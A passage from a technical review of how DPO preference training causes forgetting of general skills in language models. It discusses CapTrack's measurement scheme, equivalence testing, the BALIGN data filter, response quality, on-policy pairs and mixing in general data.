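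| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 84.15 | 79.27 | −4.88 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.08 | 83.85 | −0.23 |
| Mean | | 81.52 | 79.21 | −2.31 |

F is 2.31 points and R is 3.33. A team that accepted an average loss of up to three points would approve this model, even though its instruction following fell by six points and its coding by almost five. The team would reject the model if it applied the three-point limit to each skill separately. Kim and colleagues say they aim to maximise R − F, which is positive here. That formula counts one point of preference accuracy as equal to one point of average general skill, but few users would weigh them equally.

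### CapTrack's measuring scheme

Thede and colleagues' CapTrack scheme sorts 28 existing benchmarks into its three groups and keeps the results separate. Some benchmarks appear more than once because the researchers score them in different ways.

| Group | Skill or behaviour | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Can do | Knowledge, mathematics and coding | MMLU-Pro, PopQA, GSM8K, LiveMathBench, HumanEval, MBPP |
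| Can do | Reasoning in several steps | MATH, SuperGPQA |
| Can do | Using information in the prompt | HotpotQA, BoolQ |
| Can do | Keeping to facts and evidence | RAGTruth, TruthfulQA |
| Can do | Coping with reworded questions | Reworded MMLU-Pro and GSM8K |
| Can do | Coping with unfamiliar kinds of question | WinoGrande, HellaSwag |
| Can do | Coping with other languages | MGSM, XTREME |
| Does by default | Answering or refusing | GSM8K, HarmBench, RULER with the question removed |
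| Does by default | Covering the important points without adding others | RAGTruth, ELI5 |
| Does by default | Length, caution and formatting | MT-Bench (first turn), OASST1 |
| Executes reliably | Following instructions | IFEval, FollowBench |
| Executes reliably | Keeping to an output format | MMLU-Pro and GSM8K with a required format |
| Executes reliably | Using software tools | BFCL, MNMS |
| Executes reliably | Remembering earlier turns | MT-Bench (second turn), StructFlowBench |
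| Executes reliably | Handling long texts | RULER, LongBench-V2 |
| Executes reliably | Citing sources | HotpotQA, QASPER |

Many of the tests have simple scoring rules, such as whether a program passes its test cases or whether software can read a response in the required format. For 14 of the 52 metrics, GPT-4o-mini judges the responses. It makes one small decision at a time, such as whether a source supports a single claim, and is not told which model wrote the response. When Thede and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across judges. A change of 1% or 2% on one of these metrics could therefore come from the choice of judge.

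CapTrack reports each change relative to the starting score:

$$\text{relative deviation}=100\%\times\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{before}}}$$

A deviation above −1% counts as no forgetting, −1% to −5% as minor, −5% to −10% as moderate, −10% to −20% as major, and anything below −20% as catastrophic. Because these percentages are relative to the starting score, they allow comparisons across accuracy, response length and refusal rates, but they also exaggerate changes in skills that start with low scores. A fall from 90 to 87 points is minor (−3.3%), but a fall from 12 to 9 is catastrophic (−25%). In the medical experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised one small Gemma model's accuracy in classifying causal claims by 349.8%, which was possible only because its accuracy started at 22% or lower. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. A team that uses the scheme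 should also report raw scores, and should set its limits in points when starting scores differ widely.

Averages can also hide losses. In CapTrack, models with almost no average change across all the benchmarks often had large losses in one of the three groups. Among pairs of metrics, 67% had a correlation weaker than 0.3, so a few general scores cannot replace all the others. A team with a small budget could still drop some of the tests whose scores did move together.

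### What CapTrack found about supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Thede and colleagues used the scheme on seven models with between 4 and 80 billion parameters: three from the Qwen family and two each from Llama and Gemma. They trained each model on law and, separately, on medicine, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The supervised fine-tuning sets contained 60,000 examples, half of them specialised. The preference sets contained 126,000 pairs, 40% of them specialised. Every run made one pass through its data.

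Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than DPO in both fields. But its learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was five times DPO's, because the researchers chose rates that gave similar improvements in the new field. They therefore ran a control in which both methods had the same number of examples, share of specialised data, learning rate and batch size. The average change was about −2.7% for DPO and −12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. DPO's average in the original runs was −2.4%, so the different training conditions explain little of the gap.

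DPO caused less forgetting, but not merely because it taught the models less. In the main experiments, it improved scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by more than supervised fine-tuning did for five of the seven models. However, the benefits were small for several models, and supervised fine-tuning did better on some of the medical tests.

This comparison may not have tested plain DPO. Thede and colleagues describe the standard DPO loss, but their list of settings includes an "RPO α" of 0.2. In common training software, a setting of this name adds a retention term. If the DPO runs used it, the result applies to DPO with that extra protection, and plain DPO might have caused more forgetting. The researchers also appear to have trained each model only once per method. They repeated the tests with three seeds, but at a temperature of zero this is little help in estimating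 how much a second training run would have differed.

DPO's average loss was small, but scores on the multilingual tests fell by roughly 9% after training on legal preferences. These tests cover school mathematics in ten languages, including Bengali and Chinese, and reading comprehension in six. The losses came mainly from Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger losses, up to 29.4% for Llama. DPO also made Llama models refuse fewer unsafe requests, which lowered their refusal score by 7.1%, and it reduced the Qwen models' tool-use score by 5.3%.

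Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. For most skills, model family mattered more than size. It is hard to say why, because families also differ in their earlier training, which developers mostly do not disclose.

When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, some of the losses shrank or disappeared. The Llama models' score for instruction following was 13.5% below the starting point after supervised fine-tuning and 1.7% below it after DPO. Their coverage, the share of the important points that their answers included, went from 14.1% below the starting point to 4.8% above it. Mathematics partly recovered, but coding results were inconsistent and the models remained worse at keeping track of earlier turns. The general pairs in the preference data, which included reasoning and coding, may have contributed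 to the recovery. Thede and colleagues warn that a score may recover even if the behaviour has not, for instance because a model can raise its coverage by padding its answers. A team can check for this by reading a sample of answers from all three stages.

### When a change in behaviour counts as a loss

Wrong answers to arithmetic problems harm almost any user, but shorter answers may not. Supervised fine-tuning on legal data lowered CapTrack's verbosity score by 39.3% for Gemma and 35.8% for Llama, both catastrophic drops under the severity bands. Thede and colleagues note that concise, uniform answers may be an advantage in some fields. They present the scheme as a way to expose such changes and leave developers to decide which are harmful.

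Refusals raise the same difficulty. A model that complies with more unsafe requests has become worse by most developers' standards. CapTrack's test with incomplete requests is harder to interpret. It cuts the last 100 tokens, including the question, from a long prompt, and the score drops when a model refuses instead of attempting a response. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after supervised fine-tuning. A refusal would annoy someone who wanted help with a half-finished request, but a hospital might prefer it to a guess.

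It is best to decide before training which direction of change is a loss, and to record an acceptable range for each behaviour. If the preference pairs are meant to shorten answers, the target tests should measure length, and the retention tests should check whether the shorter answers still contain what the user needs. This check is necessary because shorter answers can be less useful. Gemma's coverage fell by 18.5% in the same legal experiments, and across CapTrack's results, changes in length tended to accompany changes in how well a model kept to earlier instructions.

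### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

After scoring a model, a team has to decide whether a small fall is real. The usual significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that nothing has changed. Even if they don't, the skill may still have declined, because an evaluation with too few questions can miss even a large loss. A smaller evaluation therefore makes it easier to conclude wrongly that the skill survived. Singh makes this objection to claims that compressed models, which take up less memory than the originals, perform just as well. None of the 16 such claims Singh examined had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable.

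Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin m, the largest difference it would accept. It then tests two hypotheses about the true change in accuracy, Δ:

$$H_{01}:\ \Delta\le -m\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{02}:\ \Delta\ge m$$

The first hypothesis is that the skill fell by at least m, and the second is that it rose by at least m. If the team can reject both, each at the 5% level, it can conclude that the change is smaller than m in either direction. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) credits it to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann.

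In practice, the team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks whether all of it lies between −m and +m. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. For a skill such as mathematics, where any improvement is welcome, only the lower limit matters, so the team can use the first test alone, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. For response length, both limits may matter.

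### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly before preference training and 68% afterwards, with 50 answers changing from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 650 | 50 |
| Wrong before training | 30 | 270 |

A simple calculation treats the two scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions, and adds their variances. The half-width of the 90% interval is then

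$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1000}+\frac{0.68\times0.32}{1000}}\approx 0.034$$

or about 3.4 percentage points. The change lies somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This interval contains zero, so the fall is not significant, but it also contains a loss of five points.

But both models answered the same questions, and 920 of the 1,000 results did not change. Those questions reveal nothing about which model is better. The simple calculation includes the luck of drawing easy or hard questions in both scores, although this luck affected both models equally. The paired calculation, which Kübler and colleagues derive, uses the shares of lost and gained questions:

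$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.05+0.03-(0.05-0.03)^2}{1000}}\approx 0.015$$

The half-width is now about 1.5 points, and the interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5. It excludes zero, so the model has probably become worse. An exact test supports this conclusion. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 50 of the 80 changed questions would be losses less than 2% of the time.

Whether the skill counts as preserved depends on the margin. With a margin of four points it does, because the whole interval lies above −4, but with a margin of three points the team cannot make that claim. For the company in the earlier example, the data do not show whether the loss is within its one-point limit, because the interval extends to both sides of −1. The company would have to test more questions or treat the result as a failure.

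The paired calculation requires a record of which questions each model answered correctly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, had 5,000 results for each condition but had not linked them across conditions, so its equivalence test had to rely on the averages of three runs. Readers can't do the paired calculation from published totals either. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the fall of 4.88 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment is a net loss of eight. If the model lost eight problems and gained none, the exact test would give a probability of 0.4%, which is strong evidence of a decline. If it lost 14 and gained six, the probability would be 5.8%, and the evidence would be weak.

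Some questions are also related to each other. MGSM, for example, contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and ten translations of one problem provide less information than ten different problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) groups related questions when it calculates the error for MGSM, and it recommends using paired differences where practical.

### How many questions a test needs

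Singh gives a formula for the number of questions that a test requires. Suppose first that only a fall matters, so that the team checks the lower limit alone. If a share d of the answers changes between right and wrong, and the true change in accuracy is zero, this single test has an 80% chance of success with roughly

$$n\approx\frac{6.18\,d}{m^2}$$

questions. When 8% of answers change, as in the worked example, a margin of two points requires about 1,240 questions and a margin of one point requires about 4,950. GSM8K has around 1,320 test questions and could support the first margin but not the second. By the same formula, HumanEval's 164 problems could support a margin of about 5.5 points. A limit of one point on coding is therefore meaningless if HumanEval is the only coding test. And if the model has in fact lost a little, the required number is higher still.

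A team that needs to test both limits needs more questions. Singh uses the same formula for the full equivalence test, but with that many questions the chance of passing both one-sided tests is only about 60%. To raise it to 80%, the team has to replace 6.18 with 8.56, so the example with a two-point margin would need about 1,710 questions.

Singh's measurements come from compressed models, where the median share of changed answers was 12%. Preference training deliberately changes how a model responds and may change more answers than that, so a team should estimate d from a trial run. The net change in accuracy is a poor guide to d. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of Singh's comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these.

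Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found five of ten pairs of models equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten at 0.03. *NOLLI* (2026) allowed a difference of ten percentage points between English and Korean versions of its puzzles. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although four of them showed a statistically significant difference of up to 4.8 points. The equivalence and the differences are both real, but a ten-point margin would be far too wide for most retention tests. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose a margin of three points on a 100-point scale because this is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. A team that fine-tunes a model can instead set the margin by asking how many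 extra errors its users would tolerate, as long as it does so before it sees the results.

Testing many skills creates two further problems. A team that checks 20 skills for significant losses at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even when nothing has changed. False alarms also accumulate when a team compares many versions of a model, so *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines paired questions with a correction for multiple comparisons. With equivalence tests, the problem is that a model that has lost nothing may still fail. A team that requires every skill to pass does not need a correction, because a single failure blocks the claim of equivalence. But if each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the chance that all ten pass is only 11%. The team can use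 more questions for each skill, or reserve strict margins for the few skills that matter most to its users.

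## Choosing the preference pairs

Two sets of preference pairs can teach a model the same behaviour but damage its general skills by very different amounts. Once a team has set its tests and limits, it has to decide which pairs to train on. It can filter pairs by their statistical properties, look for better responses, or have the model write the responses itself.

### Scoring each pair for risk

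Kim and colleagues propose a filter called BALIGN. It gives every pair three risk scores before training, adds them up and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

One score uses the reference margin, which is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the reference model gives the two responses:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y^-|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)$$

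Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The reference margin describes the pair before training starts, whereas the reward margin m measures what training has changed. If both responses in the earlier worked example had 50 tokens, their averages would be −2.0 and −2.2, and the reference margin would be 0.2.

Kim and colleagues argue that a large margin in either direction is risky. If it is strongly positive, the model already ranks the chosen response higher, so the update changes the weights without teaching the model much. This is consistent with the DPO gradient, which initially gives such a pair the same weight as any other. If the margin is strongly negative, they argue, training has to reverse a strong preference, which takes a large change. This argument is less convincing, because the DPO loss depends only on change relative to the reference model and doesn't require the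 model to reverse its ranking. The squeezing effect is another reason to be wary of large positive margins, since the rejected response in such a pair is often already improbable.

The risk score treats the two directions differently:

$$s_{\text{margin}}=\alpha\max(0,-\Delta p_{\text{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\max(0,\Delta p_{\text{ref}})$$

The team set α to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because positive margins had done more harm than negative ones in its experiments. With this setting, a margin of +0.8 scores 0.6 and a margin of −0.8 scores 0.2.

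Another score uses the difference in length, Δℓ = |y⁺| − |y⁻|. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average change per token in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. The reward margin, not multiplied by beta, then splits into two parts:

$$m=|y^+|\,r^+-|y^-|\,r^-=\frac{r^++r^-}{2}\,\Delta\ell+(r^+-r^-)\,\frac{|y^+|+|y^-|}{2}$$

The part on the right grows when the model treats the tokens of the two responses differently, which is what the developer wants. The part containing Δℓ can grow just because the responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 300, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The reward margin rises to 5, and with a beta of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, although the model has not learned to tell the responses apart.

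The score for length has the same form as the score for the margin, with a setting γ in place of α:

$$s_{\text{length}}=\gamma\max(0,-\Delta\ell)+(1-\gamma)\max(0,\Delta\ell)$$

Kim and colleagues add that a big difference in length makes the update larger without adding information about the preference. But the size of the update also depends on the total number of tokens, and this score does not penalize two very long responses of equal length.

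The last score measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with general benchmark data. The team used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and makes rare words count more. They compared each pair's prompt and chosen response with every text in the general collection and averaged the similarities to get a score, τ, between 0 and 1. They argue that texts with similar vocabulary change the same weights and so interfere with each other, while texts with different vocabulary produce updates nearly at right angles. They did not measure those angles, and similar texts could also change the weights in a helpful direction.

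The filter rescales each score so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and adds them:

$$s=\tilde s_{\text{margin}}+\tilde s_{\text{length}}+\lambda\,\tilde\tau$$

The tildes mark rescaled scores, and λ sets the weight of word overlap (1 for Llama and 2 for Qwen). Because the rescaling uses the lowest and highest values, one pair with an enormous difference in length can squeeze all the other length scores towards zero, so a team should remove such outliers first. The calculation takes little compute, since it needs at most one pass over the data with the reference model, and DPO needs the log-probabilities from that pass anyway.

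### Do the scores predict forgetting?

To test each score separately, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, by that score, split it into fifths, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. The table gives forgetting (F) and target gain (R) in percentage points.

| Fifth of the data | Margin: F | R | Length: F | R | Word overlap: F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
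| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

All the runs used the same number of pairs, so the amount of training cannot explain these differences. The reference margin gives the clearest result. Forgetting stays below one point in every fifth except the riskiest, where it reaches 3.48 points and the model also learned the least. A team could probably get most of the benefit by dropping only that fifth.

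Forgetting also tends to rise with the length score, though less steadily. Word overlap does not predict forgetting, contrary to the argument about interfering updates. It does predict target gain, perhaps because pairs that read like benchmark questions are unlike most of the preference data. The researchers report only one run for each fifth, so small differences, such as the one between 0.37 and 0.52, may be noise.

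### How much of the saving comes from selection

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained two models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each case, they kept 5% of the pairs, a little over 2,100, and compared the results with those from a random 5% and from the full dataset.

| Preference and model | Full data: F | R | Random 5%: F | R | BALIGN 5%: F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
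| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

BALIGN's subset beats the full dataset on both measures in every row, but most of the reduction in forgetting came from training on less data. For Llama on harmlessness, the random subset achieved 97% of the reduction, and selection mainly raised the target gain, from 7.00 to 10.82 points. In the other rows, the random subset achieved between 58% and 73% of the reduction. Every run made three passes through its data, so the full dataset meant about 1,000 updates and a 5% subset about 50. The team did not report a run on the full dataset that stopped after 50 updates, so it is unclear whether fewer pairs or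 fewer updates reduced the forgetting.

Training on a small subset can still cause substantial forgetting. Selective DPO trains extra models on parts of the data and keeps the pairs with the lowest validation loss. When it was also limited to 5% of the pairs, Llama lost 5.41 points of general skill in harmlessness training, as much as with the full dataset. Qwen lost 3.42 points, more than twice its loss with the full dataset. Selective DPO's gains on the target preference were among the highest. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal, even if random selection is hard to beat on forgetting.

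The comparison also included OGS, which keeps examples whose gradients are at right angles to those of general data and so should, in theory, protect other skills directly. On harmlessness, both models forgot more when trained on the OGS selection than on the random subset. On helpfulness, Qwen forgot less with OGS but learned nothing (R was −0.26). This was not a full test of the idea, because OGS was designed for supervised fine-tuning and the researchers applied it only to the chosen responses, which leaves out half of the DPO gradient.

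On helpfulness with Llama, BALIGN's average was 1.23 points higher than random selection's. Almost nine tenths of that gain came from HumanEval, where BALIGN solved nine more of the 164 problems, while its instruction-following score was 1.72 points lower. Across all four rows, BALIGN matched or beat random selection on coding and always beat it on mathematics, but never beat it by more than 0.03 points on instruction following. BALIGN's instruction-following score ended between one and two points below the starting model's in every case.

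The target gains also need caution, because R measures only how the model ranks given responses. Llama's gain of 10.82 points brought it to 56.07% on held-out harmlessness pairs, still not far above chance. Neither people nor a judge model compared the answers the trained models wrote, so the experiment does not show that BALIGN's models behave better.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the comparison with five values of beta between 0.01 and 0.5. Lower values generally favoured target gain and higher values favoured retention, and BALIGN gave the best trade-offs across the range. Removing the margin or length score from the filter made forgetting worse, and removing word overlap reduced the target gain. This agrees with the experiment on fifths. However, they tuned α, γ and λ separately for each model on validation data. All the results also concern the same five benchmarks, so a team that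 cares about another skill, such as French, would have to check whether the filter protects it.

### The quality of the two responses

None of BALIGN's scores measures the quality of the chosen response. Pan and colleagues studied its effect using Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources and ranked them by a reward model's scores. In one series of runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one.

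The table shows part of the results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. The prompts came from Open Assistant 2 (4,603) and UltraFeedback (41,633).

| Training pairs (chosen over rejected) | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, low over worst | 15.2 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 77.5 |
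| Open Assistant 2, best over high | 19.6 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 78.4 |
| Open Assistant 2, best over worst | 20.9 | 72.3 | 62.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback, low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback, best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 80.4 |

Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses in UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses moved it by only 2.9. They were mainly interested in such gains, but their results also bear on retention. With Open Assistant prompts, poor chosen responses lowered the model's instruction-following score by 7.8 points, and the best ones lowered it by two. With UltraFeedback, instruction following improved in every run. The same loss function can therefore improve or weaken a skill, depending on the data.

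Pairs with better chosen responses often also have a wider quality gap between the two responses, so the gap might be the real cause of the improvement. The researchers therefore tested each factor separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. With the chosen responses held constant, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Instruction following also hardly changed with the gap, but when the chosen responses were poor, it fell slightly below the starting model's 74.3, to 73.8 with a wide gap and 72.3 with a narrow one.

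The earlier formula for the model with the lowest DPO loss suggests why. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in texts that rarely appear among the chosen responses, the ratio in that formula changes little for texts that are common among them. The choice of rejected response still matters. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs of similar refusals made a model less likely to refuse. A response's quality score is a weak indicator of its similarity to the chosen response, its length or its probability under the reference model, and displacement, squeezing and BALIGN's scores depend on these properties.

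"Quality" here is also measured by one reward model, which may score a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one. For mathematics or code, a team can check the chosen answers directly and should do so before trusting the score.

### Who wrote the responses

Public preference datasets mostly contain off-policy pairs, whose responses come from other models. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared these with on-policy pairs, whose responses come from the starting model, while keeping the DPO loss and the number of pairs the same. The prompts for both kinds came from UltraFeedback, as did the off-policy responses, and a reward model chose the better and worse response for each prompt.

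With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs did better than off-policy pairs by 5.72 points on AlpacaEval's mathematics prompts and 7.02 on its coding prompts. Off-policy pairs did better by 2.85 points on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. These figures are based on a judge model's preferences, so the mathematics and coding gains do not directly show that more answers were correct.

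Li and Khashabi then trained on an equal mix of on-policy and off-policy data. The table gives the UltraFeedback results. The average covers eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

| Training pairs | Tulu-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.52 | 59.72 | 24.36 | 60.88 |
| Off-policy | 14.23 | 60.02 | 27.87 | 61.67 |
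| On-policy | 15.17 | 59.70 | 27.28 | 62.09 |
| Half of each | 20.64 | 61.14 | 29.41 | 63.06 |

The mixture scored highest in every column, and did so again with HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset. The headline figure, an average improvement of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval over on-policy or off-policy pairs alone, matches only the results for Tulu; the average over both models and datasets is about 4.5 points. When the researchers varied the proportions, an equal split did best on AlpacaEval. Average skill did not fall meaningfully in any run in the table, but the eight benchmarks include no mathematics, coding or translation, so the experiment does not test whether any kind of pair protects those skills.

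The mixture may have worked because its responses were more varied, since UltraFeedback contains responses from many models. To test this, the researchers made Llama's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or asking for different answers. The responses got worse, and so did the models trained on them. Asking for different answers lowered the benchmark average to 58.27, which is 2.61 points below the starting model. On-policy pairs can therefore damage general skills when the responses are poor.

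Quality mattered for the off-policy half of the mixture too. Li and Khashabi compared filtering UltraFeedback by total reward, by probability under the starting model, by the gap in reward, and by dissimilarity between the two responses. Filtering by total reward gave the best AlpacaEval results unless they kept as much as half of the data. This supports Pan and colleagues' finding, though the studies are not fully independent because they share a dataset, a starting model and a reward model.

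Pan and colleagues tested smaller shares of on-policy data, in which the model itself wrote the rejected responses. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2. However, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were poor, the same share raised AlpacaEval by only 1.9 points.

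### When only the rejected responses come from the model

A team might try to combine the best of both by taking chosen responses from a stronger model and sampling fresh rejected ones from its own model throughout training. Pan and colleagues show that this turns DPO into something close to supervised fine-tuning. The reason is a property of any model's own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

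Early in training, all pairs have a weight near 0.5, so the downward pushes on the rejected samples cancel out on average. This leaves the upward push on the chosen responses and a weak pull towards the reference model.

The experimental results match the calculation. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 62.0 on MMLU and 74.5 on IFEval, close to the 61.6 and 74.1 from supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. Ordinary DPO, which paired those chosen responses with the fixed worst responses, scored higher on both (64.8 and 77.4). Fresh rejected responses did not help the model keep its skills here, although they slightly raised the AlpacaEval score, from 36.5 to 37.6.

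### Why on-policy training may forget less

The best evidence that on-policy data protects old skills comes from reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

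The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model, π₀, to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The most thorough test used a small image network that had learned to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many ways to solve the task. After further training on digits alone, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

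A further test examined whether the algorithm itself or the solution it reaches reduces forgetting. The researchers calculated the correct digit labels that required the smallest divergence from the starting network and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help because it usually finds a solution close to the starting model, and supervised fine-tuning on good data can do the same.

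A simple case shows why. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and words its correct answers in many different ways. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, each correct answer becomes twice as probable, and the divergence from the new model to the old one is log 2, or about 0.69. This is the smallest divergence possible for a model that always answers correctly. If training instead makes the model always give one particular wording that had a probability of 1%, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a more general result, but it requires assumptions that neural networks do not strictly meet. It also concerns the divergence from the new model to the old one, which predicted forgetting slightly less well (93%) than the divergence from the old model to the new one.

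For preference training, the most relevant experiment compared four methods on the science questions.

| Method | Source of responses | Trains on wrong answers too | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | High |

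SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so the protection came from using the model's own answers rather than from learning from wrong ones. This result may not carry over directly to DPO, because the test covered one task and one small model, SimPO has no reference model, and the learning rates were at least twice the one that Kim and colleagues used for DPO. Thede and colleagues found that, with mostly off-the-shelf data, DPO caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although a retention term may have helped.

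*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, also found no catastrophic forgetting when EuroLLM-9B was trained with DPO on responses from another model, aya-3B. However, EuroLLM-9B's scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often did not rise at all, while on-policy pairs improved 10 of 14 results. The researchers attribute the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is smaller than EuroLLM-9B, so quality may have played a part.

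How recently the model wrote its responses may also matter. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it. Li and Khashabi also sampled their on-policy pairs only once. None of these studies tested whether refreshing the pairs also reduces forgetting in DPO, but a team that has the resources for the extra sampling has a reason to try it.

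A team can also track the divergence itself during DPO by sampling the reference model's answers to held-out prompts like those used in training, then calculating how much log-probability those answers have lost on average since training began. This average estimates the divergence in Shenfeld and colleagues' formula. It can help a team choose between two sets of pairs that produce similar target gains, but it is a single number for the whole model and does not show which skill is at risk.

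## Combining specialised and general data in one training set

To try to protect skills that its specialised pairs do not cover, a team can add general data and train on both together. The general examples act on the same weights and can offset some of the harm from the specialised pairs, but they also slow progress on the target behaviour or lengthen training.

### How much general data cancels the harm

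Let s be the gradient of the average loss on the specialised data, and g the gradient of the average loss on the general data. Training moves the weights against these gradients. If w is the general data's share of the total loss, one step with learning rate η changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\big[(1-w)\,s+w\,g\big]$$

To a first approximation, the general loss changes by the dot product of g with this step:

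$$\Delta L_{\text{general}}\approx-\eta\big[(1-w)\,s\cdot g+w\,\|g\|^2\big]$$

It therefore does not rise if

$$(1-w)\,s\cdot g+w\,\|g\|^2\ge 0$$

When s·g is zero or positive, the two kinds of data do not conflict, and any value of w, the share of general data, satisfies the condition. When s·g is negative, w must be at least −s·g/(‖g‖² − s·g). For example, if ‖g‖² is 1 and s·g is −0.25, w must be at least 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. At that share, the specialised data contribute 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2 and the general data contribute 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the general loss does not change.

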